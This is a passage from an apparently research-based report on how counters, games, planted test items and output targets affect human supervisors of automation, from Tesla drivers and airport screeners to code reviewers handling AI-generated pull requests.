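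Better monitoring would also make hesitation a larger share of the remaining failures. In the last row of the table, hesitation accounts for about 22% of the errors that the driver misses or handles too late. If monitoring cut the share of errors that go unnoticed from 15% to 5%, hesitation, which a camera cannot detect, would account for nearly half of the remaining failures.

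## The case for rewarding attention instead of use

Driver monitoring can shorten lapses in attention, but it doesn't make the driver's job less dull. Some road-safety researchers think a game could, as long as drivers score points for watching the road. By their reasoning, points and badges can help, and the problem with Tesla's is that drivers earn them for miles driven without intervening.

Ronald Schroeter, who studies driving at Queensland University of Technology, proposed the idea in July 2016. Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players hunt cartoon creatures in real streets, had just come out, and a Tesla on Autopilot had recently hit a truck in the first deadly crash of its kind. Hutchinson (2016), in *How Pokemon Go is helping road safety researchers*, quotes his suggestion that the driver might have had a better chance of seeing the truck if he had been scanning the road for a Pikachu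 projected onto the windscreen. Schroeter thought that telling drivers at the start of a trip to watch at all times was a poor solution. Schroeter and Steinberger (2016), in *PokÉMon DRIVE*, developed his idea into a concept for partly automated cars but did not test it on drivers.

The theory behind rewarding attention treats boredom as a signal that a person's effort would be worth more elsewhere. Steinberger, Schroeter and Watling argue in *From Road Distraction to Safe Driving* (2017) that bored drivers look for something better to do, such as speeding or using a phone, and that designers can counter this by making the driving itself more rewarding. Some drivers already do this for themselves, for example by timing their approach to a red light so that it turns green before they have to stop.

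A supervisor gets even less feedback than a driver, because careful watching and daydreaming lead to the same result as long as the car makes no mistakes. A game could provide the missing feedback.

### Stars for not braking

Steinberger and colleagues tested CoastMaster, a phone game for drivers, on 32 men aged 18 to 25 in a driving simulator. Each man drove a quiet 16-minute route twice, once with the app on the windscreen and once without it. The app changed colour as the car approached or passed the speed limit. Before each of six drops in the limit, it also challenged the driver to coast down to the new speed and awarded up to three stars for doing so without touching the pedals.

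With the app, the men spent 28% of their time speeding instead of 34%, and when they did speed, they exceeded the limit by less. They also slowed down earlier for new limits. They reported less boredom, although that difference could be due to chance. Fifteen said they had tried to improve their star ratings, and three said they ignored the stars or didn't care much about them.

At the end of the second drive, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a school bus. Men using the app took 3.11 seconds to slow almost to a stop, and the others took 2.57. If the whole difference came from braking later, a car at 28 miles an hour would have gone about 22 feet farther. With so few drivers, this difference could also be due to chance.

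Steinberger and colleagues offer two explanations for the slower response. The drivers may have been looking at the phone, since they glanced at it about 18 times on average during the six challenges. Or they may have hesitated to brake because braking would spoil the challenge. The second explanation matches Chuck Cook's worry about the live mileage count, except that these drivers were in a simulator and the game counted stars instead of miles. The game rewarded attention to speed signs, but it also took stars away for braking. A design meant to reward careful driving can therefore still penalize the action an emergency requires.

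### Two and a half hours on a simulated motorway

In *Preventing the risks of monotony related fatigue while driving through gamification* (2019), Bier, Emele and colleagues used a longer drive and a game that did not penalize emergency braking. Thirty-one people drove the same simulated stretch of German motorway on three days, for about two and a half hours each time. They drove once alone, once with a passenger who chatted from a script, and once with the game.

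The game started nine times per drive. Each time, the driver tried for one minute to hold the lane, speed or distance to the car ahead as exactly as possible. Three spoken questions about the surroundings followed, such as how far away the next car was. Drivers earned points, could compare themselves with others, and knew that the top scorer would win a €50 voucher.

| | Alone | With a passenger | With the game |
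|---|---|---|---|
| Change in sleepiness on a nine-point scale | +2.23 | −0.35 | +1.35 |
| Unintended lane departures per driver | 54.8 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| Crashes into the ditch or central barrier, all drivers | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Out-of-place road signs recognized afterwards, out of 3 | 2.42 | 2.03 | 2.84 |
| Time to react to a wild boar, in seconds | 1.95 | 1.82 | 2.04 |
| Drivers who hit the boar | 30% | 30% | 37% |

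The game made drivers less sleepy and steadier in their lane, and they noticed more of their surroundings. The large fall in crashes is weaker evidence, because a few drivers had most of the crashes. The spread of the figures implies that one driver had all four crashes in the game condition and that at least one had five or more when alone.

The boar ran into the road near the end of the drive, and the game did not help drivers avoid it. The small differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, and Bier and colleagues suspect the test came too late to be informative, because everybody was slow by then. Still, the clear gains were in skills that drivers practised in the game, such as holding a lane and noticing roadside details. Neither experiment found that a game made people better at responding to a sudden hazard, which is the most important part of a supervisor's job.

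The benefit may also wear off. For most of the drive, players' position in the lane varied by 4 to 9 centimetres less than when they drove alone, but near the end the difference was 3 centimetres. A Tesla owner would have such a game for months, and an experiment of this length cannot show whether it would stay interesting for that long.

### Games for cars that steer themselves

Both experiments scored people on their manual driving. In *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an automated Renault prototype drove 40 people around a closed test track. After half an hour of videos and planned takeovers, the car repeated a three-minute lap until its occupants were bored. On the sixth lap, 25 of them had a two-minute conversation with a voice agent built on an OpenAI model. The agent asked what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 sat in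 silence.

People who talked to the agent became less sleepy, and at the next rating they were less sleepy than those who had not. That rating came about a minute after the conversation ended, so the study cannot show how long the effect lasts. Opinions of the agent varied. One participant found it "alerting, but, yeah, really boring", and others said it made it harder to concentrate on the road.

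A chat that wakes the driver up in time for a takeover request is useful in a Level 3 car like this one, where the driver may look away, but a Level 2 driver has to notice the problem without being asked. All the participants took over on the last lap, but Cockram and colleagues do not report how well they did it. They describe earlier simulator work by Mahajan and colleagues, in which drivers with a simple voice agent were 39% more likely to take over successfully. Neither agent kept score, so these results support giving supervisors something to do rather than showing them any kind of counter.

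In *Spot'Em*, Wintersberger, Rathmayr and Lingler (2023) describe a game they designed for Level 2 automation, in which drivers help the car by pointing out other objects in traffic. They expected the game to keep drivers aware of their surroundings. In a laboratory test with 20 people, players looked more intently at the vehicles ahead.

An idea similar to Schroeter's Pikachu did less well in a 2024 study. In *Can You Hazard a Guess?*, Goodge, Pollick and Brewster tested whether augmented reality could make side tasks in a partly automated car less harmful. Participants watched 40 clips of real roads while either collecting gems by looking at them or copying a phone number into a keypad. Each clip stopped just before a possible hazard, and participants chose which of four things would happen next. Both tasks made their predictions significantly worse, even when the gems floated over the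 road itself, according to Glasgow City of Science and Innovation. People can evidently look at the road while paying attention only to the game.

Predictions improved when the display drew attention to the developing hazard a few seconds beforehand, and they improved more for people collecting gems than for those using the keypad. But the researchers knew where each hazard was, whereas a car could put a Pikachu on a truck only if it had already detected the truck, in which case it could also brake. The supervisor is there for the hazards the car misses, and a game that uses the car's sensors to place its targets could draw the driver's eyes away from those hazards. *Spot'Em* partly avoids this because the driver does the searching. However, if a driver points at something the car has not detected, the car cannot tell whether it is a real hazard or a mistake.

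### Planted weapons in hand luggage

Airports get around this problem by planting fake hazards as tests. Security screeners check X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which hardly ever appear. In a method called threat image projection, the machine adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it planted the item. If it did, the screener checks the image again without the fake. If it did not, a colleague searches the bag.

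An airport screener's hit rate, the share of planted items the screener finds, is a supervision counter in everyday use. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is too low, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on it. Screening is similar to supervising automation because the screener spends hours watching for something rare, but the X-ray machine makes no decision for the screener to overrule.

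The case for planting images rests on laboratory findings that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, attribute this to people needing stronger evidence to say "yes" when the answer is nearly always "no". Planting more targets should lower this raised intervention threshold. The feedback may also help with motivation.

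In the largest test of the method, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rates were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item.

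Screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted ones. An airport can use the score to compare screeners, but shouldn't expect someone who scores 90% to catch 90% of real weapons. Buser and colleagues have good evidence that the score measures detection, but they can't show that planting images improves detection, because all their data came from an airport that planted images throughout and they had no comparison group.

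Planted images do not prevent the vigilance decrement either. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes an airport study in which, under high workload, the hit rate on planted images began to fall after ten minutes and fell faster as the shift went on. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the European Union also limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, so regulators evidently do not rely on planted images alone to keep people alert.

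### Counting false alarms as well as hits

A hit rate has an obvious flaw as a target, because a screener who flags every bag will score 100%. A fair score also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless bags that the screener flags. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for problems like this, combines the two into a measure of sensitivity:

*sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

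Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Suppose two screeners each see 100 test bags with a weapon and 100 without.

| | Weapons caught | Harmless bags flagged | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 20% | 1.28 + 0.84 | 2.1 |
| Ben | 80% | 5% | 0.84 + 1.64 | 2.5 |

Ben is better than Anna at telling a weapon from a hairdryer, but he catches fewer weapons because he wants to be surer before he presses the button. If he flagged bags as readily as Anna, with 20% false alarms, the same formula predicts that he would catch 95% of the weapons. A manager who saw only the hit rates would think Anna was the better screener and send Ben for training he doesn't need. The airport should instead train Anna to read the images and encourage Ben to flag bags when he is less sure.

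The two numbers thus distinguish failing to notice from hesitating to act, but they are harder to collect than a hit rate. Buser and colleagues could not calculate false alarms because the machines recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected in total, and many of those bags did contain a prohibited item, such as an oversized bottle. Some systems can insert a picture of a whole harmless bag, but only where the screener cannot see the real luggage. A software team could measure false alarms more easily by mixing edits it knows to be sound with edits that contain a planted bug.

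### Ways to score well and supervise badly

People can learn what a planted event looks like. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, and 34% looked unrealistic, including 65% of those showing loose items in trays but only 8% of those with a bag. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere a smuggler would be silly to put it, such as on top of a small purse. A screener who looks for these flaws can get a high score without getting any better at finding bombs.

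Screeners can also raise their scores by remembering the pictures. Each fake weapon appeared in four pictures taken from different angles, and the airport that Buser and colleagues studied had to replace only some of its pictures each year. The average hit rate rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from greater skill and how much from familiarity with the pictures.

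The feedback can also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see weapons only in planted images may relax when they learn that no image was planted. They should become more alert, because whatever looked suspicious is really in the bag. A developer who gets used to planted bugs could make the same mistake and treat a strange line of code as harmless after learning that it was not part of the test.

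A score also has to be based on many events before it can reliably measure one person's performance. At the airport, it took roughly 100 planted images per screener for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences rather than luck, and more once most screeners were scoring near the top. Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, and hence more images, if the score has consequences for the individual. If code reviewers vary about as much as screeners do, and a team plants a bug in one pull request in fifty, each reviewer would need to read 5,000 pull requests to see 100 planted bugs. At ten a day, that takes about two years. Twenty reviewers together would read that many in five weeks, so a company could use planted bugs to measure how well a team reviews long before it could use them to decide whom to promote.

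Real faults are far too rare to use for measuring drivers' attention. Fred Lambert estimates that a couple of thousand miles pass between critical interventions, so collecting 100 would take about 200,000 miles. A car could show harmless symbols on the windscreen instead, but that would measure whether drivers notice and respond to symbols, not whether they brake when the car is about to make a mistake.

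The simplest alternative is to give drivers points for every takeover, and the earlier formula for the intervention threshold shows what would go wrong. A streak adds its value to the cost of taking over, while a reward, *b*, is subtracted from it:

*p = (c − b) / L*

As before, *c* is 1 and *L* is 100,000. A reward worth 0.5 halves the threshold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. A reward worth 2 makes the threshold negative, so the driver gains by taking over even when certain that nothing is wrong. The formula leaves out the dangers of needless takeovers, such as braking in front of a close-following truck. In software, the same reward would give developers a reason to reject good edits.

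Awarding points only for necessary takeovers would avoid this, but somebody has to decide which ones were necessary. The airport knows the answer because it planted the weapon, but when a driver brakes and the car might have stopped by itself, nobody can be sure what would have happened. Tesla's engineers simulate that for some interventions. A score based on their results could at least avoid penalizing drivers for takeovers that prevented a crash, but it would still miss cases where the driver should have taken over and didn't.

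## Do streaks, badges and leaderboards change what people do?

A score can affect supervision only if it changes people's behaviour. The best evidence on whether scores do this comes from websites and learning apps, which can add or remove a counter for thousands of people at once. This evidence is about counters themselves, unlike most research on fading attention. But the people studied were writing code, voting on posts or doing sums, not supervising a machine.

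### When GitHub removed its streaks

Until May 2016, a developer's profile on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, showed their current and longest streaks of consecutive days with a contribution. On 19 May GitHub removed both numbers without warning. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing behaviour before and after a change they had not arranged. They reconstructed the daily streaks of 433,138 developers from about 290 million contributions.

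The share of developers on a streak of at least 20 days fell immediately after the removal, in one of the largest drops in three years. Streaks also dropped sharply around holidays and server failures but usually recovered within weeks, whereas long streaks stayed less common after the removal.

| | With the counters | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks of at least 14 days that went on to pass 100 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
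| Average length of streaks over 14 days | almost 26 days | 22 days |
| Days with a single contribution, in streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |
| Weekend share of contributions, all developers | 21.88% | 21.79% |
| Weekend share, developers who reached a 20-day streak | 24.33% | 23.99% |

The first two rows compare streaks that began in early 2016 and early 2017, and the others compare the year before the removal with the year after. Removing the counters clearly reduced very long streaks, in which developers went months without a day off, but hardly changed the share of their work they did at weekends. Estimates for the weeks just around the removal show a larger fall in weekend work, but they range from 2 to 10 percentage points depending on how many weeks they include. The totals imply that the whole sample made about 8% more contributions in the year after the removal than in the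 year before.

Moldon and colleagues had no comparison group that kept its counters, so other causes may explain some of the difference between the two years. The sudden drop in May is harder to explain that way.

Some developers seem to have kept their streaks going by making just one contribution on some days. These single-contribution days were most common towards the end of long streaks, where they made up over 40% of days before the removal. Moldon and colleagues doubt that contributions made only to extend a streak were much use, although they did not measure the quality of the code. A Tesla owner can keep a streak of days going with as little effort, by switching the system on for a short trip. But the only way to keep a streak of intervention-free miles while using the system is not to take over.

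Some developers kept up their streaks after GitHub removed the counter. About 1,600 people in the sample had copied the template for a public challenge to code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up as soon as the counter disappeared, but others still reached 100 days and often stopped before day 105. Developers with streaks of more than 200 days did not abandon them immediately either. David Moss also finished his first long streak before Tesla had a counter for it. Hiding the mileage count might therefore have the least effect on the enthusiasts with the longest streaks.

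Moldon and colleagues also argue that developers had copied their friends' streaks. Before the removal, 38.6% of developers who had ever had a streak of eight days or more were connected to another such developer. A year later the figure was 26.5%, but it counted only streaks from the previous 12 months, so it would have fallen even if nobody had copied anyone. The correlation between friends is a fairer test, and it fell for streaks of 15 days or more but not for eight-day streaks. This is modest evidence that making streaks easier to share, as Tesla did in the summer of 2026, makes people pursue them harder.

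### The last stretch before a badge

People tend to work harder as they approach a reward, which psychologists call the goal-gradient effect. Customers with a coffee shop loyalty card, for example, buy coffee more often as they get closer to the free cup. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) looked for the same pattern on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The site awards its Electorate badge to users who have voted on 600 questions.

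In the days before they earned the badge, users voted on more questions and fewer answers. Once they had it, their voting on questions fell almost immediately to near its old level. Anderson and colleagues explain this with a model in which each user has a preferred mix of activities and dislikes departing from it. Users place little value on a distant badge because they may leave the site before earning it. As the badge gets closer, it becomes worth changing their habits for a few days.

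Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, showed that part of the rise is a statistical illusion. People are more likely to cross a threshold on a busy day than on a quiet one, so the day they earn a badge looks unusually busy even if they ignore badges altogether. For a threshold that is high compared with a day's activity,

*expected actions on badge day = average + variance / average*

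Suppose a user casts ten votes on a random half of days and none on the rest. The average is 5 and the variance is 25, so the formula gives 10 for the day the user earns the badge. This is correct because the user can reach 600 only on a day when they vote, and they cast ten votes on each of those days. The graph would show activity doubling even though the user's behavior hadn't changed.

Hoernle and colleagues then allowed for this effect in a model of 6,916 people who earned the Electorate badge between 2017 and 2019. About 21% responded strongly, voting much more before earning the badge and almost stopping afterwards. Another 42% showed no response, and the rest fell in between. In a separate survey of 70 users, 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part in the site. Fewer than one voter in 500 ever earns Electorate, so the proportions may differ among casual users.

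A badge's effect depends on the activity as well as the person. *On the Causal Effect of Badges* (Kuśmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2018) studied badges that Stack Overflow introduced two years after it opened, which reward users for doing something for the first time. It compared changes in behaviour around each introduction with changes around randomly chosen dates. The badges had a detectable effect only when users otherwise got little out of the activity. There was an effect for editing the description of a topic label, which takes effort and mostly helps other people, but none was detected for offering a reward for an answer to one's own question, which is already useful to the person offering it.

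If drivers behave like these users, any reluctance to take over should be strongest in the last miles before a badge, and in perhaps a fifth of drivers. It should be weaker when a takeover has an obvious benefit, such as avoiding a lorry, than when the car is only drifting a little. A researcher who looked only at averages might miss it, because if one driver in five waits an extra second, the average delay grows by only a fifth of a second.

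### What people do after a streak breaks

*On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven experiments that varied what an activity log showed while keeping people's actual behaviour the same. In one, which the researchers describe in INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, everyone did four strength exercises, but the app told some participants that it had not logged the last one. When choosing what to do next, 66% of those with an intact streak picked another strength exercise, compared with 58% of those whose streak appeared broken. All of them knew they had done four in a row, so the difference came from the display.

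Breaking a streak had a larger effect when people blamed themselves and a smaller one when they could repair the streak. Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping a streak becomes a goal of its own, separate from getting fit or learning a language. Almost half of participants were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or restore a streak.

That willingness gives a rough value for a streak in the earlier formula for the intervention threshold. Suppose the advertisement lasts 30 seconds and a takeover causes five seconds of inconvenience. A streak worth one advertisement then equals six takeovers, and protecting it makes the threshold seven times as high. As with the detour in the study by Roy's team, the figure holds only if people give up safety as readily as time, and nobody in these experiments had to give up safety.

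In an early summary of related work in the Baker Retailing Center's *Funded Phd Research*, the effects appeared regardless of the streak's length, and discouragement after a broken streak faded with time. A driver may therefore want to protect the miles on the display even before they reach the thousands.

App designers worry about broken streaks because disappointed users may leave. In supervised driving, a reset could also help, because a driver whose count has just gone back to zero has little to lose from the next takeover and so less reason to delay it. But a disappointed driver may also use the system less, which would be bad if Tesla is right that the system is safer. The driver's explanation for the reset probably matters too. Someone who took over because the car chose the wrong parking space can blame the car. Alex Roy, who touched the wheel by accident on his drive across the United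 States, blamed himself, and Silverman and Barasch's results suggest that such a break would be more discouraging.

In most of this research, people keep a streak by doing something. *The motivating power of streaks* (Mehr, Silverman and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that people could also lose by stopping. Across six experiments with 4,493 participants, some earned a payment that rose with each consecutive task, and others earned a larger fixed payment. Those on the rising scale completed more tasks, although standard economics predicts that people work more for more money. According to a summary in Harvard Business Review (2025), they also took fewer breaks when a break reset the bonus, in jobs such as simulated food delivery and deciphering CAPTCHAs.

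Tesla's mileage count resembles this arrangement, since the driver keeps it by not interrupting the automation. An employer may welcome workers who don't stop, but part of a supervisor's job is to interrupt. The comparison is loose, though, because the participants were being paid and skipping a break hurt no one.

### Randomized trials with schoolchildren

Laboratory streaks last minutes, so trials in ordinary life are a useful check. In *Streaks to Success?*, Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (2025) ran a six-week trial of messages about a maths app with 60,000 pupils in Peru during their summer break. They randomly assigned pupils to receive messages about their streak of completed weekly assignments, personal reminders with praise, generic reminders, or no messages.

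| | Used the app at least once | Weeks active, among those who used it |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5.3% | 31.7% |
| Streak messages | 8.1% | 41.1% |
| Personal reminders | 9.1% | 38.6% |

Personal reminders brought in slightly more pupils, while streak messages were associated with more regular use among those who came. These effects roughly cancelled out, so total use was about the same. Aulagnon and colleagues saw no sign that the streak messages put anyone off. Both approaches worked about equally well, so a company that wants people to come back could use personal reminders, which don't give people a streak to lose.

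They also mention two companies that reached opposite decisions about streaks. Duolingo, a language-learning app, reported that highlighting streaks increased its daily users by 1% and the number still active after 14 days by 3%. Khan Academy, an education website, dropped its streaks because events outside a learner's control could break them and discourage the learner. Tesla owners with a security gate at the end of their street similarly complain that it breaks their streaks.

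Rankings can have larger effects when there is something to win. Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (*Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology*, 2023) ran a contest in an app that helps Indian children read English. They randomly divided 138 schools, with about 9,300 pupils, into two groups. In one group, a prominent leaderboard ranked pupils by stories read, and the top 1,000 won six books each. Pupils in this group read an average of 3.1 stories during the contest, compared with 2.1 in the other group, a difference of 45%.

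The trial combined the ranking, the books and the notifications about the contest, so it cannot show how much effect the ranking had alone. Pupils in the other group also had a leaderboard, though it was less prominent and carried no prizes. The odds were also good, since about one in five contestants could win, whereas Meta's token leaderboard had room for about one employee in 340.

The evidence on lasting effects is mixed. In the 12 weeks after the contest, former contestants still read more, at 0.70 stories each against 0.40. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, the extra voting stopped as soon as users had their badge. *The ABC of digital health* (2026), a framework for designing health apps, cites older experiments in which rewards weakened people's own interest in an activity and leaderboards made them less satisfied over time. If a counter creates a habit, such as letting the car sort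 out its own mistakes, people could keep the habit after the counter is removed.

### Driving for a perfect Safety Score

Tesla owners clearly wanted to raise their Safety Score, although it graded them on driving by hand. In 2021 Tesla gave the test version of Full Self-Driving first to about 1,000 owners with a perfect score of 100, and a few weeks later to those with 99. The evidence on how owners responded is anecdotal.

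One owner, who also held Tesla shares, described his own attempt in CleanTechnica. His score was between 96 and 98 until he braked hard for a yellow light, which brought it down to 92. Later, a collision warning on the way to a football match cut that drive's score to 62 and his total to the low 90s. He then stopped aiming for perfection, but while the prize was still within reach he gradually worked his way back, reaching 99 after a few weeks of adjusting his driving.

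InsideEVs reports that other owners, whom it does not name, went further. They coasted towards every junction, let whole lanes of traffic go by to avoid a penalty for following too closely, and planned routes with fewer traffic lights, and some kept spreadsheets. Coasting and leaving a gap are sensible habits, but choosing a route with fewer traffic lights can raise a score without making anyone a better driver. These stories come from people keen enough to talk about their scores, so they leave out owners who looked at the number once and forgot it.

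Access to the software was a much bigger reward than confetti, so the episode provides little evidence of what people will do for a number alone. But InsideEVs reports that some owners still cared about a perfect score after it no longer affected who got the software. The CleanTechnica writer expected the opposite, because Tesla hid the score from drivers once they had access, leaving them little reason to maintain it. Comparing how hard those drivers braked before and after the score disappeared would have been a natural experiment much like GitHub's.

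### Tokens spent on nothing

Employees can raise a token count without changing how they do their jobs. The reports of pointless tasks at Amazon and nonsense projects elsewhere show that some employees pad their totals, but not how many do it or how much of the total is padding.

Token counts are easy to pad because an agent can run unattended, whereas a developer keeping up a GitHub streak had to turn up every day. If an idle agent used a million tokens an hour, it would use 720 million in 30 days, slightly more than the average Meta employee used in the month that made the company's leaderboard famous.

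An employee may do this without wanting to win. A script that uses up tokens overnight would be enough for someone who, like Gergely's Microsoft engineer, only wants to avoid standing out as a light user.

Padding the usage count wastes money, but it need not weaken supervision, because nobody has to review a program that everyone involved intends to delete. The danger is greater if the agent doing this busywork can reach real systems while its owner is asleep, and greater still if the employee raises the count with real work by starting more tasks than anyone has time to check. A manager who sees only the total cannot tell whether it comes from harmless padding or from real code that nobody has reviewed.

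### Are streaks dark patterns?

If people respond to counters even when doing so doesn't benefit them, a company that displays one may be manipulating them. Researchers call such designs dark patterns. A widely used definition, from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), describes them as interface choices that benefit an online service by "coercing, steering, or deceiving users" into decisions that they did not intend and that may harm them. The researchers searched about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 examples, including countdown timers and low-stock warnings. They found deceptive designs on 183 of the sites.

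In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured how well dark patterns work by offering American adults a dubious identity-protection plan. About 11% accepted when the offer was neutral. Mild dark patterns raised that to 26%, and aggressive ones, which made people click through several screens to refuse, raised it to 42%. The experiment did not test streaks, but it shows that design alone can lead many people to accept an offer they would otherwise have declined.

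A visible, optional streak is easy to defend against the charge because it is a true record, which a countdown timer may not be, and the user can ignore it. Many badge winners on Stack Overflow evidently ignored their badges. Some people also want a streak. Omar Qazi's community tracker was logging disengagements before Tesla displayed them, and participants in Silverman and Barasch's experiments felt a greater sense of accomplishment when the app logged an intact streak. Removing every number people might chase would also remove numbers that help them keep their resolutions.

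Critics can answer that a streak can still affect people who understand how it works. People in the exercise experiment knew they had completed the fourth exercise, and the display still affected them. Tesla also benefits if streaks keep subscribers paying, and it does not define the interventions that end a streak. The definition of a dark pattern concerns harm to users, but a driver who delays a takeover also endangers people who never agreed to take part.

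The effect of an optional streak, badge or leaderboard depends largely on whether people feel free to ignore it. A driver can ignore a number on a screen, but an employee may not feel free to ignore a leaderboard that their manager reads. In *Beyond Riding*, Hsieh, Regan and colleagues (2025) review earlier research on how ride-hailing companies use cash challenges, badges and points to keep drivers working long hours, and how this makes it harder for drivers to set their own limits.

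By this definition, Tesla's streak of days is a weak candidate, because it steers people towards using a product they already pay for, and they can satisfy it with one short trip. The mileage count is a stronger one, because it rewards drivers for not taking over, even though Tesla tells them to take over whenever they feel unsure. It would fully qualify if it led drivers to put off takeovers they would otherwise have made. Only evidence about drivers' behaviour can show whether it does.

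### From more activity to worse supervision

On this evidence, some people respond strongly to counters, many do not respond at all, and the average effect is often small. The effect on activity is the finding that can be applied most safely to supervised automation. A streak of days should lead some owners to use the system on more days, and a ranking by token use should lead some employees to use more tokens.

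None of these researchers measured whether people watched something more carefully or noticed its mistakes. A developer who uses an agent on more days because of a streak may read every edit or skim them all, and GitHub's records would look the same either way. The finding about skipped breaks is closer to Chuck Cook's worry, but resting from a dull task is not like braking for a hazard. The CoastMaster players' slower braking is closer still, but it could have been chance, and the players were controlling the car's speed themselves.

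## What happens to code review when AI use is pushed and measured

Unlike GitHub's streak data, a company's pull requests show who reviewed each change, whether the reviewer wrote anything, and whether anyone later reversed the change. In 2026, researchers used such records to follow reviewers as AI tools multiplied the code they had to check. None of the studies tested streaks or badges. One company studied had an output target, and the other findings concern heavier AI use or the supervision of agents in general.

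### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limit on tokens and encouraged experiments, so the conditions for using AI were unusually good.

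This target was an output number for the whole engineering organization, not a badge or a personal streak. But as with the pay for merged changes discussed earlier, delaying a bad change also lowered the number.

Output did double, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. Comparing the two periods does not separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed at the company. Comparing AI users with non-users would also mislead, because early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues.

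Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after they started, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

Suppose Maya starts using an agent in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%. Over the same months Luis, who has not started using one, goes from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. His rise must have another cause, such as pressure from the target. Dividing 1.3 by 1.1 gives 1.18, so AI raised Maya's output by an estimated 18%. This estimate is right only if her output would also have risen 10% without the agent. Developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption, but the result would still be distorted if a developer began working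 harder in the same month they adopted AI.

By this method, output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The main estimate of the gain at April 2026 levels of use is 46%. The change around the date of the email was small. The size of the effect is uncertain because estimates of the average gain after adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

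The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Some of the added lines may just be wordier code, and He and colleagues could not measure the value of the new code.

### Twice the load for each reviewer

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. AI reviewers took on much of the extra work. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

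Because the total grew so much, these percentages are easier to follow as counts. The table applies them to a company that starts with 1,000 pull requests a month.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No person reviewed | 110 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,100 |

On these figures, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the total number of pull requests grew faster. The number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

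A silent approval does not prove that the reviewer was careless, because someone who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as someone who reads none. Part of the fall in human review also came from the company's decision about where to focus reviewers' attention. Late in the study, it began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Reviewers did not approve AI-written code more readily than other code either. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the order to double output, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. Reviewers seem to have given all pull requests less attention.

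The most likely cause is the volume of code that heavier AI use produced. The target probably contributed by causing a surge in AI adoption, but the study cannot show how reviewers would have handled the same volume without a target.

### Reverts and later fixes

If weaker review had let more bad code through, the company should have had to undo or repair more of it, but He and colleagues found no such increase. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly across the company and did not rise for individual developers after they adopted AI.

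The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to repair their AI-written changes. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging one, but they also opened more new features, so they were busier in general. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was 0.3 percentage points within a week and 0.6 within two weeks, and both could easily be chance.

These results deserve as much weight as the decline in review. Quality at this company did not fall quickly once reviewers stopped commenting.

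One figure suggests the opposite. At April 2026 levels of use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have dealt with old bugs that nobody had time for before, or with new ones that AI had introduced, but the records do not show which. AI also writes clearer titles, which makes fixes easier to count.

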